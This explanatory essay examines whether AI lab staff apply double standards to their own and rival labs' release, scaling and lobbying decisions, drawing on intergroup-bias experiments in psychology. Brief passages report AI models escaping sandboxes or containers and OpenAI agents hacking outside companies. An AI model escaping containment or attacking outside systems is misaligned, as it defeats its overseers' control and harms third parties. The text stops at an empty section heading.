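# Double standards in how AI lab staff judge their own and rival labs' release, scaling and lobbying decisions

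## What a double standard between AI labs is

A double standard is judging the same act differently because of who did it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product, according to WSJ's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*. Anthropic sells the same kind of product, and people inside the company describe its brand strategy as being the "healthy alternative".

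Those two descriptions may or may not reveal a double standard. Anthropic's products might really be safer, and Amodei might have meant the comparison more as a rallying cry than as a considered judgment. The wider question is whether staff at AI labs regularly call their own company's choices responsible and a rival's comparable choices reckless. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly on lab staff. The evidence comes from experiments on other groups, studies of other companies, what people at the labs have said about similar acts, and employees' testimony.

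### The definition and its neighbours

Social psychologists use the term "double standard" for applying different principles or expectations to similar situations, individuals or groups. Politi, Albzour and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring double standards in ethnicity, migration and intercultural relations*, point out that anyone who alleges a double standard claims both that the cases are equivalent and that the judge is biased. Both claims can be disputed, and the accuser's own loyalties can influence both.

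A double standard between AI labs means judging the same act differently because of which lab did it, beyond what relevant differences between the labs warrant. Suppose two labs release equally capable models, but only one publishes a system card, the document in which a lab reports its tests and safeguards. Judging the other lab more harshly is fair. A difference in verdict is direct evidence of bias only when the labs' acts are matched acts, meaning they are alike in every respect that matters to the verdict.

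Suppose staff at a lab rate their own company's release at 7 out of 10 for responsibility and a rival's release at 4. The own-lab gap, meaning how much better staff rate an act when their own lab did it, is 3 points. If the two releases are alike in every relevant way, the whole gap is a double standard. If the rival tested its model less thoroughly and deserves to lose 1 point for that, the double standard is the remaining 2 points. In real cases, people mostly argue about how large that deduction should be.

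Psychologists call a group that someone belongs to their in-group and any other group an out-group. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* reports that people see the same action as more moral when someone from their in-group takes it. In a related habit, called group-serving attribution, people blame their own group's bad acts on circumstances and a rival group's on character. In early 2026, Amodei told his employees in a memo quoted by Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's messaging was "an example of who they really are". He was explaining a rival's conduct by its character, but this would be group-serving attribution only if he explained similar conduct at Anthropic by the pressure it was under.

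Hypocrisy is a different charge, because it compares a company's words with its own actions and need not involve a rival. Here it means breaking one's own stated rule or, as the Prindle Institute puts it, holding others to a standard that one does not keep. A lab's safety framework is its policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A lab that publishes one and then skips the promised tests is hypocritical, whatever its staff think of other labs. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* makes this kind of charge when it contrasts the two companies' warnings about rapid development with their model launches and stock market filings.

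Hypocrisy and double standards overlap. *The Character of the Hypocrite* includes a double standard in its definition of hypocrisy, but adds that the hypocrite is trying to take an advantage wrongly. An engineer who sincerely believes that her employer's launch was careful and a rival's was rash could be applying a double standard without seeking any advantage.

Ordinary disagreement is easier to rule out as a double standard. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in February 2026 mocked putting ads in a chatbot, which OpenAI had decided to do. As long as Anthropic runs no ads in its own chatbot, the two companies only disagree about advertising. Staff who condemned the practice at OpenAI and then defended it at Anthropic would be applying a double standard.

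### The labs and their rivalry

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Many of the sharpest remarks about rival labs come from Anthropic and OpenAI staff talking about each other's company, partly because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

Amodei worked at OpenAI under its chief executive, Sam Altman, from 2016 to 2020, rose to vice president of research and helped launch the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, as Fortune (2026) recounted in February. He left in late 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and about a dozen other former OpenAI employees. Another Fortune (2026) article attributes the departures to disagreements over safety, commercialisation and Altman's leadership style, while the Wall Street Journal's account,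 which To Vima republished, adds quarrels over power and credit. In November 2022 rumours of an Anthropic chatbot led Altman to order one built as fast as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, according to a Reuters story that Daily Sabah carried. When OpenAI's board fired Altman a year later, directors briefly spoke to Amodei about merging the labs under his leadership. Altman returned within days, but news of the merger talks infuriated many OpenAI employees. In June 2026 the two companies took their first formal steps towards stock market listings about a week apart.

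### Release, scaling and lobbying

Three kinds of decision draw most of the praise and blame. A release decision covers whether and when a lab makes a model available, to whom, and with what safety documents. Examples are Anthropic's decision in 2022 to keep back the first version of Claude for safety research after training it, and OpenAI's decision to hurry ChatGPT out. A scaling decision is a choice to train a more capable model, or to delay or pause that training.

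Lobbying covers attempts by a lab or its leaders to shape law and public policy. Some of it is open, as when Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move too slowly for the technology. Labs can also lobby privately. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill became public through a leak, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing because of how much state law it would have overridden. Lobbying also includes political donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a political committee supporting President Trump, a donation that Amodei called "evil" to colleagues, according to the WSJ.

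Each of these decisions can be described in a flattering or an unflattering way. Holding a model back can be described as caution or as advertising how powerful the model is, and training a bigger one as keeping influence over a dangerous technology or as racing. Outsiders often cannot tell which description fits, because the facts that would settle it are internal to the company.

Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, gives examples of such facts in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). He says the most closely guarded information at frontier labs includes the lineage of base models, their perplexity losses (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and how fast those losses improve. OpenAI has since published its losses, which he considers a real concession. Members of Congress also have trouble getting such information. In a September 2026 letter from his office,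 Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs he asked for after several security incidents and had not fully answered most of his questions, including how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container.

The public relies on insiders to say whether a launch was careful or a pause sincere, but insiders know only one lab well. An OpenAI engineer learns about Anthropic's testing largely from public documents. Some of the difference in how staff judge their own lab and its rivals could therefore come from information rather than loyalty, since they may have seen reassuring test results that were never published. But they will also have seen unpublished failures, which should make some of them harsher on their own lab. If nearly all of them are more lenient towards it, information alone is a poor explanation.

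### Four checks

Four checks help distinguish a double standard from cases that only resemble one: whether the acts were alike, who spoke, whether the same speaker or body judged both acts, and whether new facts emerged between the two judgments.

The hardest part to establish is that the two acts are alike. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in the summer of 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. Anyone who cares only about whether a lab slowed down should rate the two decisions alike, but someone who thinks it matters whether an accident forced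 the decision has a reason to rate them differently. The labs' restricted cybersecurity models raise the same difficulty, because they were offered on different terms. A fair judge decides which features matter before looking at the names, and a simple way to do that is to describe both acts with the names removed.

The speaker may be a staff member, an executive or the company itself, and a remark by one is poor evidence about the others. During the Super Bowl quarrel, an OpenAI employee posted that people at the company believe in "the brighter future we are building". Fortune reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted it and wrote of a fundamental difference between the two labs' outlooks on AI. The two posts don't show what the rest of OpenAI's staff thought.

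A double standard also requires the same person to make both judgments. If one Anthropic researcher praises Anthropic's delay and another scoffs at OpenAI's pause, each may be consistent, since the first might admire both decisions and the second neither. A lab's staff could even praise their own company and criticise rivals for years without any of them contradicting himself, if each spoke up only when his opinion suited the company. The resulting public record would be slanted and would mislead outsiders, but it would not show that anyone had judged matched acts by two rules. Amodei's word for Brockman's donation is not enough to show a double standard either, because the comparison also requires his verdict on similar political spending by Anthropic.

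New facts can make it reasonable to change a verdict. A contributor to AskPhilosophers considers an older smoker who ignored advice to quit when he was young and now gives that advice to a young person. The contributor finds no hypocrisy if the smoker has honestly changed his mind. The AI labs had plenty of reason to change their verdicts in 2026. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman had been a leading advocate of faster development, but by the end of the month he was talking about the need to pace it. Critics who compare his older and newer remarks have to take the breach into account.

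New facts can also be a convenient excuse if a speaker notices them only when his own company is being judged. He is more likely to be sincere if he also revises his view of the rival. Altman did so in September, at least in public, when he backed Amodei's call to slow down and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

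### Public speech and private belief

Altman's support for Amodei is no better a guide to what Altman believes than his attacks are. Executives choose their public words for their effect on investors, customers, officials and courts. An executive who wants a rival's customers has reason to call the rival reckless whether or not he believes it, so the accusation is weak evidence of what he thinks.

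Legal risk alone gives executives reason to be careful about what they say in public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down, and that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. A chief executive might now avoid praising a competitor's pause, however much he admired it. Politics creates other pressures. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) described Altman as trying to occupy both sides of a policy divide, with his company backing investment in open AI while selling closed models.

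Executives also don't reliably report what their staff think. In a television interview in September 2026, Amodei insisted that Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, was not mainly worried about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), an essay sharply critical of the company, reports that Coxon disavowed that account almost at once.

Internal messages are somewhat better evidence, though a memo to a whole company is also written for an audience. Amodei's memo calling OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" apparently went to every Anthropic employee, just after OpenAI announced the kind of Pentagon deal that Anthropic had failed to reach. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told employees in April 2026 that the company considered Anthropic's financial figures inflated. Two people told Reuters that her messages were meant to reassure staff demoralised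 by Anthropic's growth. Both executives may have believed what they said, but they were also trying to maintain morale.

There is less evidence about what ordinary staff believe. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition in July 2026 asking Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. The signatures suggest that staff at different labs share a worry about the race. But the petition attributes "intense competitive pressure" to every lab alike, so it doesn't show whether a signatory would judge a launch by her own employer differently from the same launch by a rival. Anonymous answers about matched acts would be better evidence, as would criticism that goes against the speaker's own interests. Even people who answer candidly may not notice the standard they are applying. Zarkesh already doubted Anthropic's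 effect on the world while he worked there, but he writes that he did not fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

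## Experiments on how people explain the same act by their own group and by another

In psychology, attribution means deciding what caused someone's behaviour. The main choice is between a cause inside the person, such as character or intention, and a cause in the circumstances. A pedestrian splashed by a driver may decide that the driver is inconsiderate or couldn't have seen the puddle. The choice affects blame, because circumstances can excuse an act in a way that bad character can't. An engineer might excuse her own lab's early launch by saying that a competitor was about to launch, but blame a rival's early launch on its leaders' recklessness.

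People tend to explain an act by the actor's character even when group membership isn't involved. In *Correspondence bias*, Gilbert and Malone describe how observers conclude that a person was predisposed to act as he did, even when they have no logical grounds to. In 1979 the social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew extended a similar idea from individuals to groups and called it the "ultimate attribution error".

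According to Brown's textbook *Prejudice* (2011), Pettigrew predicted that people would make the usual group-serving attribution for bad acts, blaming the out-group's character but saying the in-group was provoked. They would take generosity by the in-group as evidence that it is a generous group, but attribute generosity by the out-group to an unusual member or an unusual situation. Someone who always reasoned this way would never think better of a rival, whatever the rival did.

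### How often the pattern appears

The best-known evidence predates Pettigrew's paper. Taylor and Jaggi (1974) asked Hindus in India, who were office workers according to Brown, to explain desirable and undesirable acts by Hindus and by Muslims. The participants attributed good acts by Hindus to internal causes and bad ones to external causes, and did the reverse for Muslims, which is the full pattern Pettigrew described. Secondary accounts disagree about whether Muslims also took part, but the abstract mentions only Hindu participants. The experiment therefore can't show whether Muslims would have explained the same acts the other way round.

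In a later review of 19 studies, Miles Hewstone (1990) found that most explanations favoured the in-group but that support for Pettigrew's full pattern was limited. Summarising his review in *Attributional Bias and Identity in a Conflict Region*, Hunter and Stringer (1999) write that the bias tended to appear on some measures and not on others within a single study. The bias was clearest when people explained good and bad outcomes, successes and failures, or differences between groups.

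Hunter and Stringer's own experiment shows that the bias can be uneven. They gave 114 boys aged 14 and 15, at religiously segregated schools in Northern Ireland, sixteen short stories about a man's behaviour towards them. In one story he returned a parent's lost wage packet, and in another he ran off with it. The man's name and school implied that he was Protestant or Catholic. After each story, the boys chose one of four explanations, two internal ("that's just the way he is") and two external.

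Catholic boys chose an internal explanation for 60% of the good acts by Catholics and 52% of those by Protestants. For bad acts the figures were 42% and 48%. Both differences are in the direction Pettigrew predicted, though neither is large. Protestant boys explained the two groups' acts almost identically, choosing internal explanations for 64% and 62% of the good acts and 50% of each group's bad acts. But in a 1991 study of violent events in Northern Ireland, which Brown describes, both Catholics and Protestants blamed circumstances for their own side's violence and character for the other's. People may show more of this bias when judging serious violence than when judging minor acts.

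In other studies, some groups showed only part of the bias. Islam and Hewstone's *Intergroup Attributions and Affective Consequences in Majority and Minority Groups* found that Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh both explained acts in ways that favoured their own group, but only the Muslim majority also explained them in ways that disparaged the other. In Amarina, Hornsey and Gallois's *Intergroup attribution bias in the context of extreme intergroup conflict*, 282 Indonesians read a newspaper article about a violent incident in the city of Ambon. Christians and Muslims both blamed character more for the other group's violence than for their own, but only the Christians made more allowance for circumstances when their own group was violent.

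A group's standing doesn't reliably predict how biased it is. The majority was the more biased group in Bangladesh, but in Hunter and Stringer's experiment in Northern Ireland it was the Catholics, who were the smaller and poorer group. We therefore can't tell from these results whether staff at a leading AI lab or at a smaller challenger would be more biased.

### Love and hate as motives

Accusations against a rival are often about its motives, which character and circumstance don't fully capture. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) compared love of one's own group with hatred of the other side as motives for fighting. They predicted that people would explain their own side's part in a conflict mainly by love and the other side's mainly by hate.

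They tested this first on 285 American Democrats and Republicans, about a fifth of them Republicans. Each participant rated the motives of either their own party or the opposing one, on a scale from 1 to 7. In a telephone survey, 497 Israelis then rated why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel, on a scale from 1 to 4. Interviewers put the same questions face to face to 1,266 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. The average ratings were:

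| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US partisans (scale 1–7) | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 | 0.23 |
| Israelis (scale 1–4) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 | 0.50 |
| Palestinians (scale 1–4) | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 | 0.24 |

Partial eta squared measures the share of variation in ratings that an effect explains, after setting aside the variation explained by other effects. Here the effect is the reversal of love and hate between the two sides. Psychologists conventionally treat values above about 0.14 as large. The American figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two, because each American rated only one side.

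All three groups showed the predicted pattern, but Palestinians rated their own side's love only slightly above its hate. The difference was clearer when people had to choose one motive. Waytz and colleagues report in their *Supporting Information* that 58% of Palestinians chose love as the stronger motive for their own side and 83% chose hate for Israelis. Among Israelis, 72% chose love for their own side and 90% chose hate for Palestinians.

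Both peoples answered the same questions, so each side's ratings of the other can be compared with the other's ratings of itself. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, close to the Palestinians' own 3.29, but they rated Palestinian love at only 2.23, while Palestinians rated it at 3.34. Palestinians rated Israeli hatred at 3.45, well above the Israelis' own 2.30. Self-reports may be flattering, so a gap between the two ratings doesn't show who was wrong. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not necessarily a mistake.

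The finding has held up in the United States. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, repeated the test on two samples of Democrats and Republicans, one of 635 people and one of 641, and got a partial eta squared of about 0.26 each time. When they retested 500 people from the second sample three months later, the figure was 0.32. They also measured how threatened participants felt by the other party, for example by its hold on positions of power. Those who felt more threatened judged the other party's motives more negatively but did not judge their own party's more positively. Hughes and Stewart didn't manipulate the feeling of threat, so it could be either a cause or a result of the more negative judgments.

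### Paying people to be accurate

Waytz and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. They had 331 American partisans rate their own party's motives, then told a randomly chosen group that whoever rated the opposing party's motives most accurately would win $12. Without the offer, participants rated the opposing party's motives 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love. With it, they rated them 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love. Each rating moved by about half a standard deviation, enough to reverse the usual pattern of rating opponents higher on hate than on love.

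That is a striking result for a small prize, but the researchers' definition of accuracy complicates it. According to the instructions in the *Supporting Information*, an accurate answer was one that matched what members of the opposing party had said about their own motives. Participants could still believe that their opponents were hateful and try to win the $12 by guessing how kindly those opponents would describe themselves. The experiment shows that partisans can work out how their rivals see themselves when they have a reason to try, but it is weaker evidence that they came to agree with that view.

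Participants with the incentive were also more optimistic about resolving the conflict (3.52 against 3.14) and less inclined to think that the other party's members could never change. This suggests that they weren't only guessing which answers would be rewarded. Their willingness to negotiate did not rise significantly.

Asking people to imagine the other side's point of view achieved less. In another study, of 498 Israelis, Waytz and colleagues told some to picture how a typical Palestinian thinks about the conflict, and others to picture a typical Palestinian caring for family and grieving for a loved one. Neither instruction changed how much love or hate participants saw in Palestinians. Across the whole sample, 91% of those who chose between love and hate as the Palestinians' motive chose hate. The more strongly people held this view, the less willing they were to negotiate, although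 the correlation was modest (r = −0.23).

### Proposals from an adversary

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. It concerns how people value an offer more than how they explain it, but the two are closely related because people who assume the other side is hostile will look for a trap in whatever it offers.

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002), Maoz, Ward and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Participants liked it less when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. The wording stayed the same whichever side was named, so these experiments come close to comparing how people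 judge identical acts by each side.

Political views mattered as well as nationality. Maoz and colleagues also attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, which was inclined towards compromise. Arabs and hawkish Jews thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while dovish Jews did not. The hawks' suspicion of their own country's government suggests that, for some purposes, their in-group was a political camp. An AI lab could divide in a similar way if its safety researchers felt closer to safety researchers at a rival than to their own sales department.

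Marking down an adversary's proposal can be rational. If the terms are vague or their effects hard to foresee, an opponent's support for the deal is some evidence that it favours the opponent. People may also read the same words differently depending on who wrote them, which Maoz and colleagues explored in a third study. For example, "security arrangements" could mean something different coming from an enemy than from an ally. But it would be a mistake to keep discounting an offer after learning exactly what it commits each side to do.

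### Why people explain acts this way

One explanation is that people protect their group's reputation because it is partly their own. This comes from social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979. They argued that people get part of their identity from the groups they belong to and want to think well of that part, so they compare their group favourably with others. They can keep the comparison favourable by crediting their group's good acts to its character and blaming its bad acts on circumstances.

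A 1980 experiment by Howard and Rothbart, which Brown describes, fits this account well. They divided people into two new groups, then tested their memory of which group had done what. Participants remembered the sources of favourable acts equally well for both groups, but they remembered the other group's unfavourable acts much better than their own group's. The groups had existed for only a few minutes, so participants had no history of conflict to draw on.

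There is only poor evidence that people who identify more strongly with a group are more biased in its favour, as we would expect if the bias protects their identity. Hunter and Stringer cite an earlier review of in-group bias in general, in which some studies found this link, some found the opposite and some found nothing. In their own experiment, the Protestant boys identified more strongly with their group than the Catholic boys did, but the Catholics were the ones who favoured their own side. The Catholics who identified most strongly did not show more of the bias. Social identity theory may still be right that people want to think well of their group, but a questionnaire about loyalty looks like a bad way to predict who will make excuses for it.

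Prior expectations are a less emotional explanation. People who already believe a group is aggressive will see aggression in a member's ambiguous act and think the act typical. In a 1976 experiment by Duncan, which Brown also describes, white observers watched one of several versions of a videotaped argument that ended with one man shoving the other. Over 90% judged the shove violent or aggressive when the man who shoved was Black, compared with fewer than 40% when he was white. Observers tended to explain the shove by an internal cause when he was Black, and more by the situation when he was white.

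In 1980, Sagar and Schofield gave Black and white schoolchildren similar short stories, and both groups of children found the same behaviour more threatening from a Black character. Duncan's result alone could reflect white observers favouring their own group, but the Black children in this study were applying a stereotype against theirs, which a wish to protect the group's reputation can't explain.

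Even someone who reasons correctly can explain the same act differently for two labs if she had different expectations of them. Suppose an employee thinks there is an 80% chance that her own lab is careful and a 40% chance that a rival is. Suppose also that a careful lab rushes one launch in ten and a careless lab rushes one in two. If each lab then rushes a launch, by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the chance that her own lab is careful becomes (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 44%. The same calculation gives about 12% for the rival. Given her prior beliefs, she is right to be more willing to attribute her own lab's launch to an unlucky month.

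But her confidence in her own lab has also fallen by nearly half. An employee who still trusts her lab after repeated rushed launches isn't reasoning like this. The starting figures also need justification, because she may have arrived at 80% through loyalty.

The remaining explanation is that people know more about their own group's circumstances. Waytz and colleagues suggest that a similar difference in knowledge affects how people judge motives. People show affection mostly within their own group and hostility mostly in front of opponents, so each side sees more of the other's hostility than its affection. Waytz and colleagues consider their results compatible with both this explanation and motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want.

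Better information about one's own group can't fully explain these results. Taylor and Jaggi's Hindu participants judged the same behaviour by Hindus and by Muslims, with no inside knowledge of the particular people involved. Knowing more about their own group should also have made them more aware of the circumstances behind its good acts, such as a tax benefit from a donation, yet they attributed those acts to internal causes. Lab employees do have inside knowledge, so better information deserves more weight as an explanation of their judgments than of judgments by people reading short stories about strangers.

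### A prediction for AI labs

What follows is a prediction from experiments on religious, ethnic and political groups, and it applies to every lab's staff equally.

OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT after rumours of an Anthropic chatbot. OpenAI employees should be more likely to attribute the rush to the rumours, and Anthropic employees to the kind of company OpenAI is. If Anthropic had hurried out Claude after rumours about ChatGPT, the explanations should be reversed. Duncan's experiment suggests that employees might first disagree about whether the release was rushed at all, since those who think their own launch was merely quick see nothing to excuse.

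The explanations should reverse for a safety concession, such as OpenAI's decision to publish its training losses. The lab's own employees would tend to credit its values, while a rival's employees would suspect outside pressure or a bid for good publicity. If two labs offered the same concession in the same words, employees should also rate it lower when it was attributed to the rival. Other experiments test whether people also differ in how much they approve of an act.

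The effect could well be weaker in AI labs than among Israelis and Palestinians or American partisans. Labs compete for customers and researchers, not territory, and some of their staff have worked for more than one lab. An employee who has worked under a rival's deadlines has less need to guess at its character. But Hughes and Stewart found a link between threat and negative views of an opponent, which suggests that explanations might turn harsher when a rival is winning customers or government contracts.

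Real explanations will also often mix character with circumstance. An Anthropic employee could say that OpenAI faced intense competition and that its leaders handled it badly, and be right about both. The prediction concerns the balance between the two kinds of explanation. It would fail if employees cited competitive pressure as readily for a rival's rushed launch as for their own lab's, and credited good values as readily for a rival's safety concession as for their own.

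## Experiments on how people judge the same act by their own group and by another

An employee could blame a rival's early launch on reckless leaders and her own lab's on competition, and still think both launches were wrong. Experimenters test for a double standard in verdicts by keeping an act the same, changing who did it, and asking people how much they approve.

### Two countries in an arms race

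*Attitudes Toward U.S. and Russian Actions* (1965), by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, found that American university students applied a double standard to similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union. This Cold War study is the closest parallel to two labs in a race.

Students who rate one country straight after the other might remember their first answers and try to be consistent, which would reduce any double standard in the results.

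Because the students were American, Oskamp couldn't tell whether Soviet students would have shown the opposite double standard. The two countries also differed in ways a fair judge might think relevant, such as how they were governed.

Eagles and Tobin (1992), in *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions*, repeated Oskamp's test with the statements that still applied and some newer ones. They gave parallel questionnaires to American and French-Canadian students. Both groups showed a double standard, though the Americans' was stronger. Gender, education and party affiliation made little difference.

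The Canadians weren't judging their own country, so people can apply a double standard in favour of a side they sympathise with but don't belong to. An outsider who admires Anthropic or OpenAI might do the same, so journalists and staff at a third lab may not be neutral judges of those two.

### Groups with almost nothing at stake

Americans had real grounds for mistrusting the Soviet Union, but in 2007 the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested whether a trivial grouping would be enough to make people judge the same act differently. According to Northeastern University (2007), each participant had to divide two tasks with a stranger, one easy and enjoyable and the other difficult and tedious. Participants could let a random procedure decide or choose for themselves, and about 88% chose to take the easy task.

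Some participants then rated how fair their own choice had been. Others rated the same choice made by someone else, whom the researchers had described as similar or dissimilar to them based on a made-up trait. People judged the selfish choice less harshly when it was their own than when an unknown person made it. They were just as lenient toward someone supposedly similar to them.

The finding was influential, but it came from only 76 people. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, tried to repeat it with 610 Americans online. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants estimated how many dots were on a screen, and the researchers randomly labelled them "overestimators" or "underestimators". Participants discussed their new groups in four-person chat rooms and reported how much they valued belonging to them. Then either they or another participant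 decided who would do an eight-minute spot-the-difference test and who would do 20 minutes of hard logic problems.

Robertson and colleagues excluded the "altruists" who had taken the harder task themselves. The remaining participants generally thought that members of the other group had acted as fairly as members of their own group, and as fairly as they themselves had. Only those who identified strongly with their new group favoured it. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists this replication as failed. That seems right for made-up groups, since a shared label did not lead most people to excuse selfishness.

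A real rivalry had more effect in a second experiment, in which Robertson and colleagues used the same tasks with 606 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Participants thought the other party's supporters had assigned the tasks less fairly than their own party's supporters had. The strength of their attachment to their party made no significant difference.

Dividing up puzzles has nothing to do with politics, yet the partisans' dislike affected how they judged it. If lab staff resemble partisans, mistrust over safety could also affect how they judge a rival lab's hiring or pricing.

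### The same policy under different party labels

Most of the evidence comes from politics, because researchers can easily attribute the same policy to either party. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan was more generous than any real American programme, paying a family with one child almost $800 a month, with full medical insurance, help with housing and a guaranteed job when benefits ended. The other was harsher than any real programme, paying $250 a month for at most 18 months in a lifetime. Cohen separately varied whether 95% of House Democrats or 95% of House Republicans supported the plan.

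On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Democrats did. The plan's generosity had no direct effect on either group's ratings. In pilot tests without party labels, liberals had preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one.

The label's effect also depended on the plan's content. Students of both persuasions rated a plan higher when it seemed out of character for its supporters. When Republicans supported the plan, for example, the generous version averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. People may trust a position more when it goes against the speaker's usual leanings, and a lab might likewise get extra credit for a decision that doesn't fit its reputation.

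Students did not think the parties had influenced them. Asked what had shaped their opinion, they rated their own philosophy of government 5.88 out of 7 and the details of the plan 5.71, but what a typical Democrat or Republican believes only 3.25. Across his four studies, Cohen found that people expected others, especially their ideological opponents, to be swayed by their party. Lab employees who sincerely deny that loyalty affects their judgment could therefore be wrong.

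In the last of these studies, Cohen found that the party label changed what people assumed the policy would do and which moral values they thought were at stake. A Republican might see a job-training scheme as helping people to help themselves if he learned that his party supported it, and as giving money away otherwise. An AI lab employee might similarly take "limited release" to mean careful testing at her own lab and exclusive access for rich customers at another.

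Each student saw only one label, so Cohen can't say which students would have contradicted themselves. But he assigned the labels at random, so the groups were alike on average and the difference between them must come from what he changed. He changed slightly more than the label, because the report also quoted politicians from both parties and their arguments differed between versions.

NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) summarises two large experiments that Ryan McKay and a colleague ran on American adults. Participants who received clear information about a policy relied less on which party supported it. Making participants think harder about the question had no measurable effect. The size of the information's effect varied from issue to issue, and some participants may have used the details only to work out what people like them were supposed to think.

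Bernstein, Martin and Zambrotta, in an account of research they published in 2023, describe a test that used real events, unlike Cohen's fictional welfare plans. They chose ten policies or actions that had occurred under both President Obama and President Trump, including drone strikes, sanctions on Iran and holding immigrants in cells, so they could truthfully attribute each one to either president. They told each participant about only one of the two presidents.

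Party loyalty affected support for nine of the ten actions among 139 college students, and for six among 192 online volunteers. On drone strikes that killed suspected terrorists and probably civilians too, Republican students' support was 0.55 points higher on a five-point scale when the president was Trump, and Democratic students' support was 0.30 points higher when he was Obama. The equivalent for AI labs would be a difference between how staff judge a decision by their own lab and the same decision by a rival.

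In another test, Bernstein and colleagues took a real statement by Martin Luther King Jr. that began "Black supremacy is as dangerous as white supremacy" and attributed it to either King or Trump. Republicans did not consider it racist from either man. Democrats did not consider it racist from King but rated it much more racist from Trump. This is the most striking result in the research, but probably the hardest to interpret, because a speaker's history can change what his words mean. The drone strike results are a better guide to how people judge acts.

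### The average effect

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, asked 951 visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Each side rated the other as much more biased. The researchers then combined 51 experiments, with 18,815 American participants in total, to test whether either side was more biased.

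Every experiment gave people closely matched information that either fit or conflicted with their politics. In 27 of them the researchers changed the source, as Cohen did. In the other 24 they changed the content, for example by reversing the result of a scientific study. The average correlation between political fit and favourable judgment was 0.245. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were about equally biased. The experiments that changed the source averaged 0.251.

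A correlation of 0.245 corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between the two versions. If lab employees rated releases for responsibility out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of this size would produce a gap of about 1 point between their ratings of their own lab and of a rival. That gap would be noticeable across a whole company but hard to detect in any one employee.

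The effect varies widely around the average. Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from 0.003, which is practically zero, to 0.486, which is equivalent to a difference of more than a full standard deviation. Cohen's experiment had the largest effect of all, at 0.696, so the bias is usually weaker than that experiment suggests. The nine unpublished studies averaged 0.139, about half the figure for published ones, which suggests that the overall average may be somewhat too high. However, a standard statistical check found no sign that small studies were missing.

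Most participants were students or members of the public, but two small samples were of people who work on policy. The effect was 0.389 among 30 American mayors and 0.199 among 88 bureaucrats, though the result for bureaucrats was not statistically significant. These samples are too small to show whether professionals are more or less biased than other people, but they give no sign that expertise removes the bias.

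Critics dispute whether these experiments measure bias. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues answer the objection that participants were only updating their beliefs rationally.

### Protests by different people and for different causes

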